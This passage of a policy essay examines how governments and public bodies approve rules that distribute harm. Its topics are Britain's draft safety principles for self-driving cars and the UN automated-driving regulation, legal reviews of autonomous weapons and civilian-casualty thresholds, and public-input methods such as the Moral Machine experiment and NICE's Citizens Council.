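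The rise in support is less impressive than it looks, because participants may have endorsed a higher standard than the one the government proposes. Many first took the phrase to mean an average driver, and accepted it only once they understood that it meant a higher standard. The facilitators used a graph that presented it as a "golden standard", and the researchers recommend defining it as the standard of "only the very best drivers". Principle 10 of the draft is less demanding. It compares vehicles with drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules, which describes many ordinary people.

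Experience on the road also affected people's opinions. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers agreed. One rural non-driver wanted the standard to be "excellent". Others worried that companies would start well and later let their standards slip.

None of the participants wanted manufacturers to set the standard or judge their own performance, and this was their clearest point of agreement. When asked what they would trust most as proof of safety, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose figures on real crashes. These views are consistent with a system in which a public authority approves each vehicle, but not if that authority relies on the manufacturer's declaration.

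The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and not representative. The workshops also had no agenda item on how to divide risk between road users, so they provide no evidence on whether people would accept more danger for one group in return for greater safety overall.

### Why there is no numerical target

A respondent to the call for evidence and a workshop participant both suggested a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport declined because British trials are too small to produce statistically reliable results for some years, risk differs between types of road, and gaps in some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the transport secretary has to decide before the cars are in general use.

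The first of these reasons is very strong in the case of deaths. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, and vehicles cover roughly 335 billion miles, or 210 million miles for every death. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer than this average, a fleet would have to drive about three times as far, or 630 million miles, without a death. A trial of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 126 years to reach that distance.

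The department therefore wants to test behaviour, and expects the fleet to be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle drives as they do. This is a plausible forecast, but a car can pass every behavioural test and then fail in a situation that no examiner thought of. The Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year, so crash figures will eventually count. A numerical safety standard could have been useful for those assessments, even if nobody could apply it before the first authorization.

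### A safer total with more cyclists killed

Principle 6 comes closest to a harm-allocation rule. It asks vehicles to minimize risk to their occupants and to others, while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This invented example shows what the words have to decide:

| Road users | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
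| Occupants | 60 | 30 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 22 | −12% |
| Cyclists | 15 | 18 | +20% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

The total easily meets the Act's aim of better road safety, but three more cyclists die, perhaps because the cars pass closer to bicycles to protect their own occupants.

Whether the increase is "disproportionate" depends on what it is compared with. A minister could call it proportionate because deaths fall by 33 among occupants and pedestrians combined and rise by three among cyclists. A cyclist could answer that risk rose by a fifth for the group with the least protection while falling for everyone else. The consultation paper is closer to the cyclist's view, stating that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft principle is weaker because it bans only disproportionate increases. It leaves the transport secretary to define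 the word, and so to decide how many cyclists' deaths the country accepts in return for saving occupants.

The example also assumes that people cycle as much as before. If automated cars made roads more pleasant and cycling increased by 30 per cent, 18 deaths would mean a risk per mile about 8 per cent lower than 15 deaths did before. Principle 6 refers to risk, so the test needs figures on how far people cycle as well as how many die.

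Even a clear breach would not necessarily stop an authorization, because the transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles but a vehicle need not satisfy each one. A firmer rule would set a limit in advance, for example that no group's risk per mile may rise by more than 5 per cent, and require published reasons for any exception.

### What fleet data can show before authorization

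The best evidence on safety comes from the United States. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, Google's sister company, on 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. By September 2025, Waymo had counted more than 127 million miles, again with large reductions in crashes for pedestrians and cyclists.

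Every group gained a great deal in these figures, so the example above looks pessimistic. But the figures come from one company in a few American cities, and another company's cars could perform differently on narrow British roads.

Such data can reveal large improvements but are likely to miss a modest increase in harm to one group. If human drivers would have injured 15 cyclists over the distance of a trial and the automated cars injure 18, chance could easily explain the difference, because a count of about 15 often varies by four in either direction. A trial has a good chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise only if human drivers would have injured about 200 cyclists over the same distance.

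British police record about 15,000 injured cyclists a year, or one for every 22 million vehicle miles, so 200 injuries correspond to about 4.5 billion miles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle covered 50,000 miles a year, they would together need 11 years to drive that far. A trial in a city with many cyclists would need fewer miles, but still far more than Britain's trials will provide. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the distance needed to measure them is impractical.

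Crash data therefore could not reveal the cyclist problem before the first authorization in Britain, but measurements of everyday driving might. Suppose 25 test cars each overtake 40 cyclists a day, which makes 30,000 overtakes in a month. If careful human drivers come within 1.5 metres in 4 per cent of cases, they would make about 1,200 close passes in that many overtakes, and chance would typically shift the count by about 35. Cars that came this close 20 per cent more often would make about 1,440, so a month of data would be more than enough to detect the difference.

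This method's weakness is that it measures close passes, and other research has to show how those relate to deaths. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, describes a European Commission paper that tested similar warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Passing distance may be a weaker predictor of injuries to cyclists. Even so, a regulator could ask every applicant for the same measurements, broken down by type of road user, and refuse to authorize a car that left cyclists less room than careful drivers do.

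### What followed the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. The minister's announcement to Parliament, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), promises a final statement for approval in 2027. Elected members will therefore vote on the principles but leave decisions on each vehicle to ministers.

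Local politicians want more say. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, examines who decides whether driverless passenger services may operate in the capital and on what criteria. The Act requires the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, to consent to services that resemble taxis. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026), a long-standing sceptic, complains that central government still dictates the timetable and counts a couple of dozen cars on test in London, all with a safety driver. There is a reasonable case for a local voice, because a principle about risk to cyclists matters much more in central London than on a motorway.

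### The United Nations regulation

Britain also has to fit its standard to an international one. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation on fully automated driving. The regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what manufacturers must provide, including an audited system for managing safety, credible test methods, continuous monitoring and stored driving data.

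After the forum's vote, the regulation still has to pass a six-month objection period. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals object by the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month. The agreement has 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the parties that took part in June voted unanimously. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement from 1998 and approved the same text under it.

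Member countries of the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals. This spares manufacturers repeated tests, but it also lets the least careful authority decide for the rest. Volkswagen's German approvals were similarly valid across the European Union.

The new regulation leaves authorities a lot of room to differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may use crash data, a model of an ideal driver or a list of behaviours, and no method is presumed better. Britain had made a similar proposal in May 2026. Two authorities could therefore accept quite different evidence under the same wording, which would give a manufacturer some reason to apply to the less demanding one.

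Officials are still working out how to apply the text. A workshop on implementation met for the first time on 15 October. That month, Japan asked whether cars that a single AI model controls end to end need separate requirements, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a car crashed.

A driverless car with UN approval will still have to pass the self-driving test before it can be used on British roads. The transport secretary could refuse a car that a laxer authority had approved, and could ask for figures on cyclists that the other authority never requested. But the government has argued against a higher standard partly to avoid adding to international requirements, and a manufacturer could use the same argument to oppose any such request.

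## Reviews of autonomous weapons

British ministers published their draft principles for self-driving cars and asked the public to comment. Defence ministries also approve weapons before anyone uses them, but the public seldom sees the evidence or the decision. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has activated it. One example is a drone that searches an area for tanks and dives at the first one it recognizes. The software's criteria for a target are a harm-allocation rule because they determine which vehicles and people the drone attacks.

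### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its armed forces have reviewed weapons under their own rules since 1974.

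The reviewer is usually a military lawyer who works with engineers and sometimes doctors. The first step is to check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether it would cause needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target at all. For a rifle, the review can more or less stop there, because the soldier who fires it has to apply the remaining rules. An autonomous weapon takes over some of that work, so the reviewer has more to examine:

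- Distinction: can the weapon tell fighters and military objects from civilians and their property?
- Proportionality: will an attack go ahead even if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage?
- Precautions: can the weapon or its operator verify the target, and call off the attack if circumstances change?

Engineers can partly measure how well a weapon distinguishes military from civilian objects, but the result depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a drone's software recognizes 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. On a desert road with 100 of each, it would classify 95 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle as military. In a town with 20 military vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones, it would classify 19 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones as military. A reviewer could reasonably approve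 this drone for the desert and forbid it in the town.

Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. It does not require an outside check or publication, and the ministry that wants the weapon normally reviews it. Estimates put the number of states known to have a formal procedure at up to about 20. Others may meet their Article 36 duty through informal reviews. States with a formal procedure mostly publish a description of it but not the results of their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn whether a reviewer has ever rejected a weapon.

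### Who signs under Directive 3000.09

The United States has published more about its procedure than most. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a senior review to the ordinary legal and technical checks. It requires two rounds of approval:

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
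| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

Four kinds of system are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects.
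- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemptions for defensive weapons are sensible, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile and few civilians are likely to be nearby. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is more doubtful. It covers both a missile that homes in on an aircraft a pilot has chosen and a system whose operator approves a long list of targets that software has suggested. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The paper favors faster US adoption of autonomy, so the argument does not come only from opponents of these weapons.

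The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber weapons and mines. A Pentagon official said in a briefing reported by Breaking Defense that it bans no particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory work or field experiments.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A similar rule might have triggered a new review of Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds, but only if someone had recognized that the change was substantial.

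The directive's main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself. The three officials who sign therefore have a great deal of discretion, and all of them work for the armed forces' own department.

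It is also unclear how often the senior reviewers have used their power. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The military may have built only exempt weapons, or its programmes may still have been experimental. The department has disclosed little since. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems of these weapons.

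### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. Previously, the department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive only every ten years. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, and it reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

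The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to still be in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions, which people often confuse with one another.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may have a classified annex. The act also adds legal reviews to the reports on lethal autonomous weapons that Congress already receives. The notice is useful, but it reaches the committees after the waiver has been issued, when the weapon may already be in use.

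A draft of the 2027 act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, would go further by writing the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could no longer drop the senior review by rewriting its own directive. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene and a record of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. In the draft, the committee also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. A testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions.

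### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Neither Article 36 nor the directive specifies how many civilians may die in an attack. Armed forces have sometimes set their own thresholds for individual strikes. Before a planned strike, analysts estimate how many civilians will be within range of the blast and how many of them will die. A relatively junior commander can approve the strike if the estimated death toll is below the threshold, but someone more senior has to decide if it is above.

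During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved all of them. Commanders may have proposed only the strongest cases, but the record contains no sign that his review saved anyone. *USA Today* reported in 2016 that in the later air campaign against Islamic State, the limit varied by area and reached ten in some places.

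The most detailed account of a change in such a limit is a December 2024 *New York Times* investigation of Israel's rules, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian lives in a strike, and only rarely ten or more. On 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, the high command let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on low-ranking fighters. The Israeli military acknowledged its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

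If officers carried out 100 strikes that each just met the limit, raising the limit from five to 20 would increase the expected deaths from 500 to 2,000. The American lung committee spent weeks on simulations before changing one weight by five points. The Israeli order took effect the day it was issued, and the public learned the details more than a year later. War makes some of that haste understandable, but an army can prepare emergency limits in peacetime, as some American states prepared triage protocols.

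How well a limit protects civilians also depends on how accurately analysts count them. The same investigation found that officers often estimated the number of people in a building from mobile phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. Suppose a building normally houses 40 people and phone data suggest that 80 per cent of the neighbourhood has left. The estimate would be 8, well below a limit of 20, even if families from nearby streets had taken shelter there and 60 people were inside. As with the American threshold for kidney listing, approving a limit does little good if nobody checks the estimates compared against it.

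Lawyers also object that the law of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, so it can't give one number for every target. Twenty deaths may be lawful if the strike stops a missile about to hit a city, while two may be excessive if the target is an empty lorry. A limit is defensible as a rule about who must decide, but it becomes dangerous if officers treat everything below it as permitted. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reports that the Pentagon issued department-wide civilian-harm rules in December 2023. The rules do not appear to set a public limit.

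### Secrecy and the people at risk

Supporters of the present arrangements argue that secrecy is unavoidable. An enemy who knew that a strike needed special approval above 20 expected deaths could keep 21 civilians beside every launcher. Published test results would show enemies how to fool a weapon's sensors. Supporters also argue against delay, because soldiers may die doing work that a machine could have done, and CSIS warns that Russia is learning from weapons it already uses in Ukraine. Supporters say the public exercises control through elected legislatures, whose members can see secret material and refuse funding.

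Legislatures sometimes refuse to approve weapons. Germany's parliament has to approve large arms purchases, and in December 2020 the Social Democrats withheld their support for arming the country's remotely piloted drones because they thought the public debate had been too short. The budget committee did not release the money until April 2022. In the United States, a week after Trump's memorandum, Senator Gallego of Arizona sent the defense secretary a list of questions, which could embarrass the department but not block a weapon (Gallego 2026). He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

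There is a strong case for keeping strike limits and sensor weaknesses secret, but a much weaker one for other information about the reviews. The Pentagon could, without helping an enemy, publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has refused and how many waivers it has granted. In 2019 it disclosed that it had reviewed none. Reviews fall well short of Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition when even these figures are secret.

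Critics reply that a better-informed legislature would still not represent the foreign civilians at risk. A British cyclist who dislikes the rules for self-driving cars can answer a consultation and vote, but a civilian in a country under attack has no vote in the attacker's elections and no way to object to the weapon. Voters in the attacking country benefit if the weapon keeps their own soldiers out of danger, even if it shifts some of that danger to foreign civilians. Gallego's letter opens with risks to American servicemembers, allies and partners. It later mentions civilians in countries that host US forces, partly because the United States could lose its bases there if those civilians were killed.

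Critics also argue that no review can settle proportionality in advance. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a road for two hours. The road is empty at 9:00, but at 10:45 a school bus is beside the only tank. The reviewer could not have known about the bus, and the commander may no longer be watching.

This argument is right about the judgement, but a review can restrict the situations where the problem arises. It could limit the drone to 15 minutes, or to an area that civilians have left, or require it to request an operator's approval before it attacks. The directive already requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request further instructions. Human soldiers also make judgements that no lawyer approved beforehand, but a soldier who sees the bus can hold fire for a reason nobody wrote down.

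### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty could give people in other countries some protection that does not depend on the attacker's legislature. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The latest conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating a binding text immediately. The campaign group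 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding rules, expressed regret. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet introduced them widely. Two more years of drafting could therefore end too late to shape the first large deployments.

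Governments also disagree about how much control a person must keep. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the terms they use. Britain's armed forces refer to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. A government can decide for itself what is appropriate, and "meaningful" is not much more exact. The Red Cross has proposed more concrete rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and would limit where, for how long and against what objects armed forces may use the others. The Pentagon already makes a similar distinction in its exemptions for defensive weapons, which cover only supervised weapons that fire at objects.

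The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia. But neither country joined those two treaties, and both have used cluster munitions since.

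## What asking the public has shown

A public body can ask patients and road users which rules they want, but a civilian in a country under attack has no say over the attacker's weapons. Researchers and agencies have tried mass surveys, citizens' panels, local community consultation, and software that learns a rule from people's choices. Methods that involve more people usually give each person less time to think.

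### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest of these attempts. From 2016, the experiment's website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session contained 13 such choices. The choices varied nine features, including the number, age and sex of the characters and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

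The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Since the car always spared one of the two groups, visitors must have saved the younger group about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

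These preferences varied by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to follow local preferences would therefore favour high-status people most strongly in the most unequal countries.

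The visitors chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) find it somewhat reassuring that age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made almost no difference to the choices of the nearly 493,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves. This helps, but people who play an online game about driverless cars may still think differently from others of the same age and sex.

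The format is a more serious problem because visitors had to choose a group and could not ask the car to ignore personal features. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered equal treatment as a third option in a 2020 study, most participants preferred it.

Germany's parliament banned choosing victims by age in 2021, when the survey's results were well known, and the survey does not seem to have influenced the ban. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain itself when a car kills one, but they do not argue that governments must follow the survey. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team suggests using such data to break ties among experts, such as the German commission's over whether the number of victims should count.

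### The Citizens Council

A panel gives people more time. The Maryland forums on ventilators, for example, gave them half a day. The best-known standing panel is the Citizens Council, set up in 2002 by NICE, the British body that advises on health-service treatments. Its 30 members broadly matched the make-up of the population. They listened to experts who disagreed, discussed a general moral question and wrote a report, which went out for public comment and then to NICE's board.

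The Council had no say on individual treatments. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) reported that critics were already calling it a "toothless tiger". The original plan was for two three-day meetings a year. This had shrunk to one two-day meeting by 2016, according to *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016), slides by NICE's chair. The slides also state that the board decides how to use the Council's findings.

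The historians Atkinson and Sheard write in *NICE* that the Council valued the lives of people of all ages equally. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured sparing younger people. The two groups faced different questions, so deliberation may not explain the contrast, but a government could get conflicting advice about age depending on how it asked.

The NICE Citizens Council voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take the severity of a disease into account (NICE Citizens Council, 2008). In 2022, NICE introduced a formal severity modifier, which gives extra weight to health gains for people with severe conditions. This replaced an earlier modifier for treatments at the end of life, so the Council's advice may have had some influence before 2022.

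The other vote concerned the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. In the NICE Citizens Council's *Rule of rescue*, 21 of 27 members wanted to keep the rule for exceptional cases. NICE declined to adopt it in its 2008 statement of principles, because it also had to consider the anonymous patients who would lose care as a result. The board overrode a large majority, but it published a reason that people could argue with.

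There seems to be no published count of how often the Council changed policy. One would be hard to make because the Council was only one influence on NICE's values; *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* also lists government policy, research, board members' experience and public consultations. Figures do exist for NICE's consultations on its guidance on medical procedures. *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions* reports that NICE changed the text on 74.3 per cent of occasions, but the category of its main recommendation on only 2.7 per cent. Relatively few responses challenged the main recommendation, so the low figure does not mean that NICE ignored objections.

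*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* finds no evidence that the Council met after 2015. NICE now runs NICE Listens, a programme that recruits people to discuss a particular question. For example, *Focusing On What Matters Most* (Murray and Shah, 2025) describes five workshops in which 55 people considered how NICE should choose topics for its guidance.

In a dialogue on severe disease, NICE found that very few participants knew at the start that its recommendations bring the health service no extra money. Paying for a new treatment therefore displaces other care, and learning this significantly changed participants' views. A quick survey would have recorded only their earlier views. But informing participants gives whoever writes the briefing a good deal of influence, as in the British workshops on self-driving cars.

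### Consultation before emergency research

Since 1996, US rules have let researchers enrol some patients in emergency trials without consent. The patient must have a life-threatening condition and be unable to consent, and there must be too little time to find a relative who can consent for them. Researchers must first consult the community where the trial will take place. The community can't veto the trial, but a review board considers its views and can refuse approval.

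Consultations usually reach few people. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes a consultation about a trial of sedatives given before doctors insert a breathing tube. Nine town halls in five regions drew 156 people, about 17 each. Most of the people consulted found the trial acceptable. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes a consultation for another planned trial, which relied on four focus groups.

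In 2019, William Feldman and colleagues reviewed US consultations on research without consent. Approval ranged from just under 60% to more than 80%, depending on the question. People were more willing to be enrolled in a particular trial themselves than to approve of such research in principle. Black Americans made up a larger share of the patients in these trials than of the people consulted.

A lack of objections is even harder to interpret than approval. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent*, a pilot study of oestrogen for trauma patients, reports that nobody opted out in advance. People can opt out only if they have heard of the trial, so this may reflect poor publicity. The researchers informed 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives afterwards.

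The purpose of the consultation is also unclear. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a review of public and patient views, notes that the regulations never clearly defined it. *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* adds that consultation is neither consent nor endorsement, and cannot make an unethical study ethical. The paper suggests consulting mainly the people most likely to be enrolled. The same advice would apply to a rule about overtaking bicycles, because a sample of all residents could easily include too few cyclists to show what cyclists think.

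### Weights learned from choices

Researchers can also turn people's choices directly into weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In these exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, but it needs another way to choose when two sets help equally many.

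The researchers first asked 100 people online which features of a patient should and should not count. They kept the three most popular: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then chose one patient from each possible pair of eight imaginary patients, making 8,092 choices in total.

A statistical model gave each patient a score, p, so that the chance of people choosing patient i over patient j is p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). These are five of the eight scores:

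| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81 per cent of the time (1 / 1.236), and the young heavy drinker over the healthy 70-year-old 60 per cent of the time (0.103 / 0.173).

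Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, so the scores could not reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. In simulations covering five years, about 62 per cent of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, patients of the highest-scoring type were matched nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

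The size of the scores hardly affected the results, which were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the scores with numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order. An approving body would therefore need to see the simulated results for each type of patient as well as the weights. If it saw only weights of 1 and 0.993, it might reasonably assume that the rule treated patients almost equally, when the rule actually treated them very differently.

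The researchers presented the method as a proof of concept and advised against using these weights on real patients. Later work also raises doubt about whether people give the same answers when asked again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same kidney choices ten times over two weeks to participants, who changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a similar study with 1,227 participants, found that answers were much steadier for some cases than for others.

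Random changes of mind need not alter a rule that pools many people's choices. If 60 of 100 people prefer patient A and 15 per cent of each side switch, A keeps 51 supporters and gains 6, so A still wins 57 to 43. The risk is greater if people change their minds in the same direction once they think harder. When they had to give their reasons, some participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A model trained on quick answers would not reflect any such shift.

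### What a majority preference may decide

Even a stable public preference may be unjust. Savulescu and colleagues describe research on emergencies, in which participants consistently prioritized non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. This finding is a good test case for deciding how much influence public preferences should have on decision rules.

If public preferences decided policy directly, disabled people would come last. Hardly anyone defends setting policy this way, and the Moral Machine team rejects it. Letting buyers program their own cars would not solve the problem either. In an earlier study, 76 per cent of respondents wanted cars to save the most lives, but they were keener to buy one that protected its passengers. At the other extreme, the philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine data "useless". Savulescu and colleagues reply that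 moral theories conflict and rest partly on intuitions, often those of a few philosophers.

They propose a middle course, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Policymakers first discard survey results that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample. They then compare the remaining preferences with several serious moral theories and with what citizens say in smaller deliberative groups. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. Policymakers exclude any preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.

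This works well when the choice is between women and men. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, have no general reason to spare women over men. Kantians, who stress equal dignity, reject the distinction, as do contractualists, who ask what people would choose without knowing who they would be.

Disability is harder, because the utilitarian answer depends on how disability affects well-being. Savulescu and colleagues note that many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and that doctors predict this poorly, but they leave open whether profound cognitive impairment should count. The procedure therefore gives some disabled people less protection than German triage law did, which ruled out disability as a criterion altogether. The procedure also depends on which theories policymakers admit. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex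 Ethics*, Savulescu concedes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way when they conflict.

*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) applies the philosopher John Rawls's version of public reason to self-driving cars. This approach starts from commitments that all reasonable citizens share, not from one religion or moral theory. A rule has to fit the most plausible system of these commitments, many of which are already in the law. Survey answers are evidence of which commitments people share, but majority support alone does not make a rule legitimate.

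On this view, a preference for non-disabled people fails if it conflicts with a shared commitment to equal standing, such as a ban on discrimination. This gives disabled people firmer protection and a reason they can accept. However, the protection depends largely on who counts as "reasonable", because the approach does not have to satisfy someone who denies that disabled people are equals.

Appealing to principles that citizens share may not produce an answer. When citizens share too few principles, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding self-driving cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers, and they accept that a society might have to prohibit the cars. The German commission found that reasonable people disagree about whether a car should swerve to kill one person instead of three. The case for using public preferences is strongest in disagreements like this. Shared principles can first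 rule out discriminatory options, and public opinion can then help choose among the rest.

### When people accept an algorithm's decision

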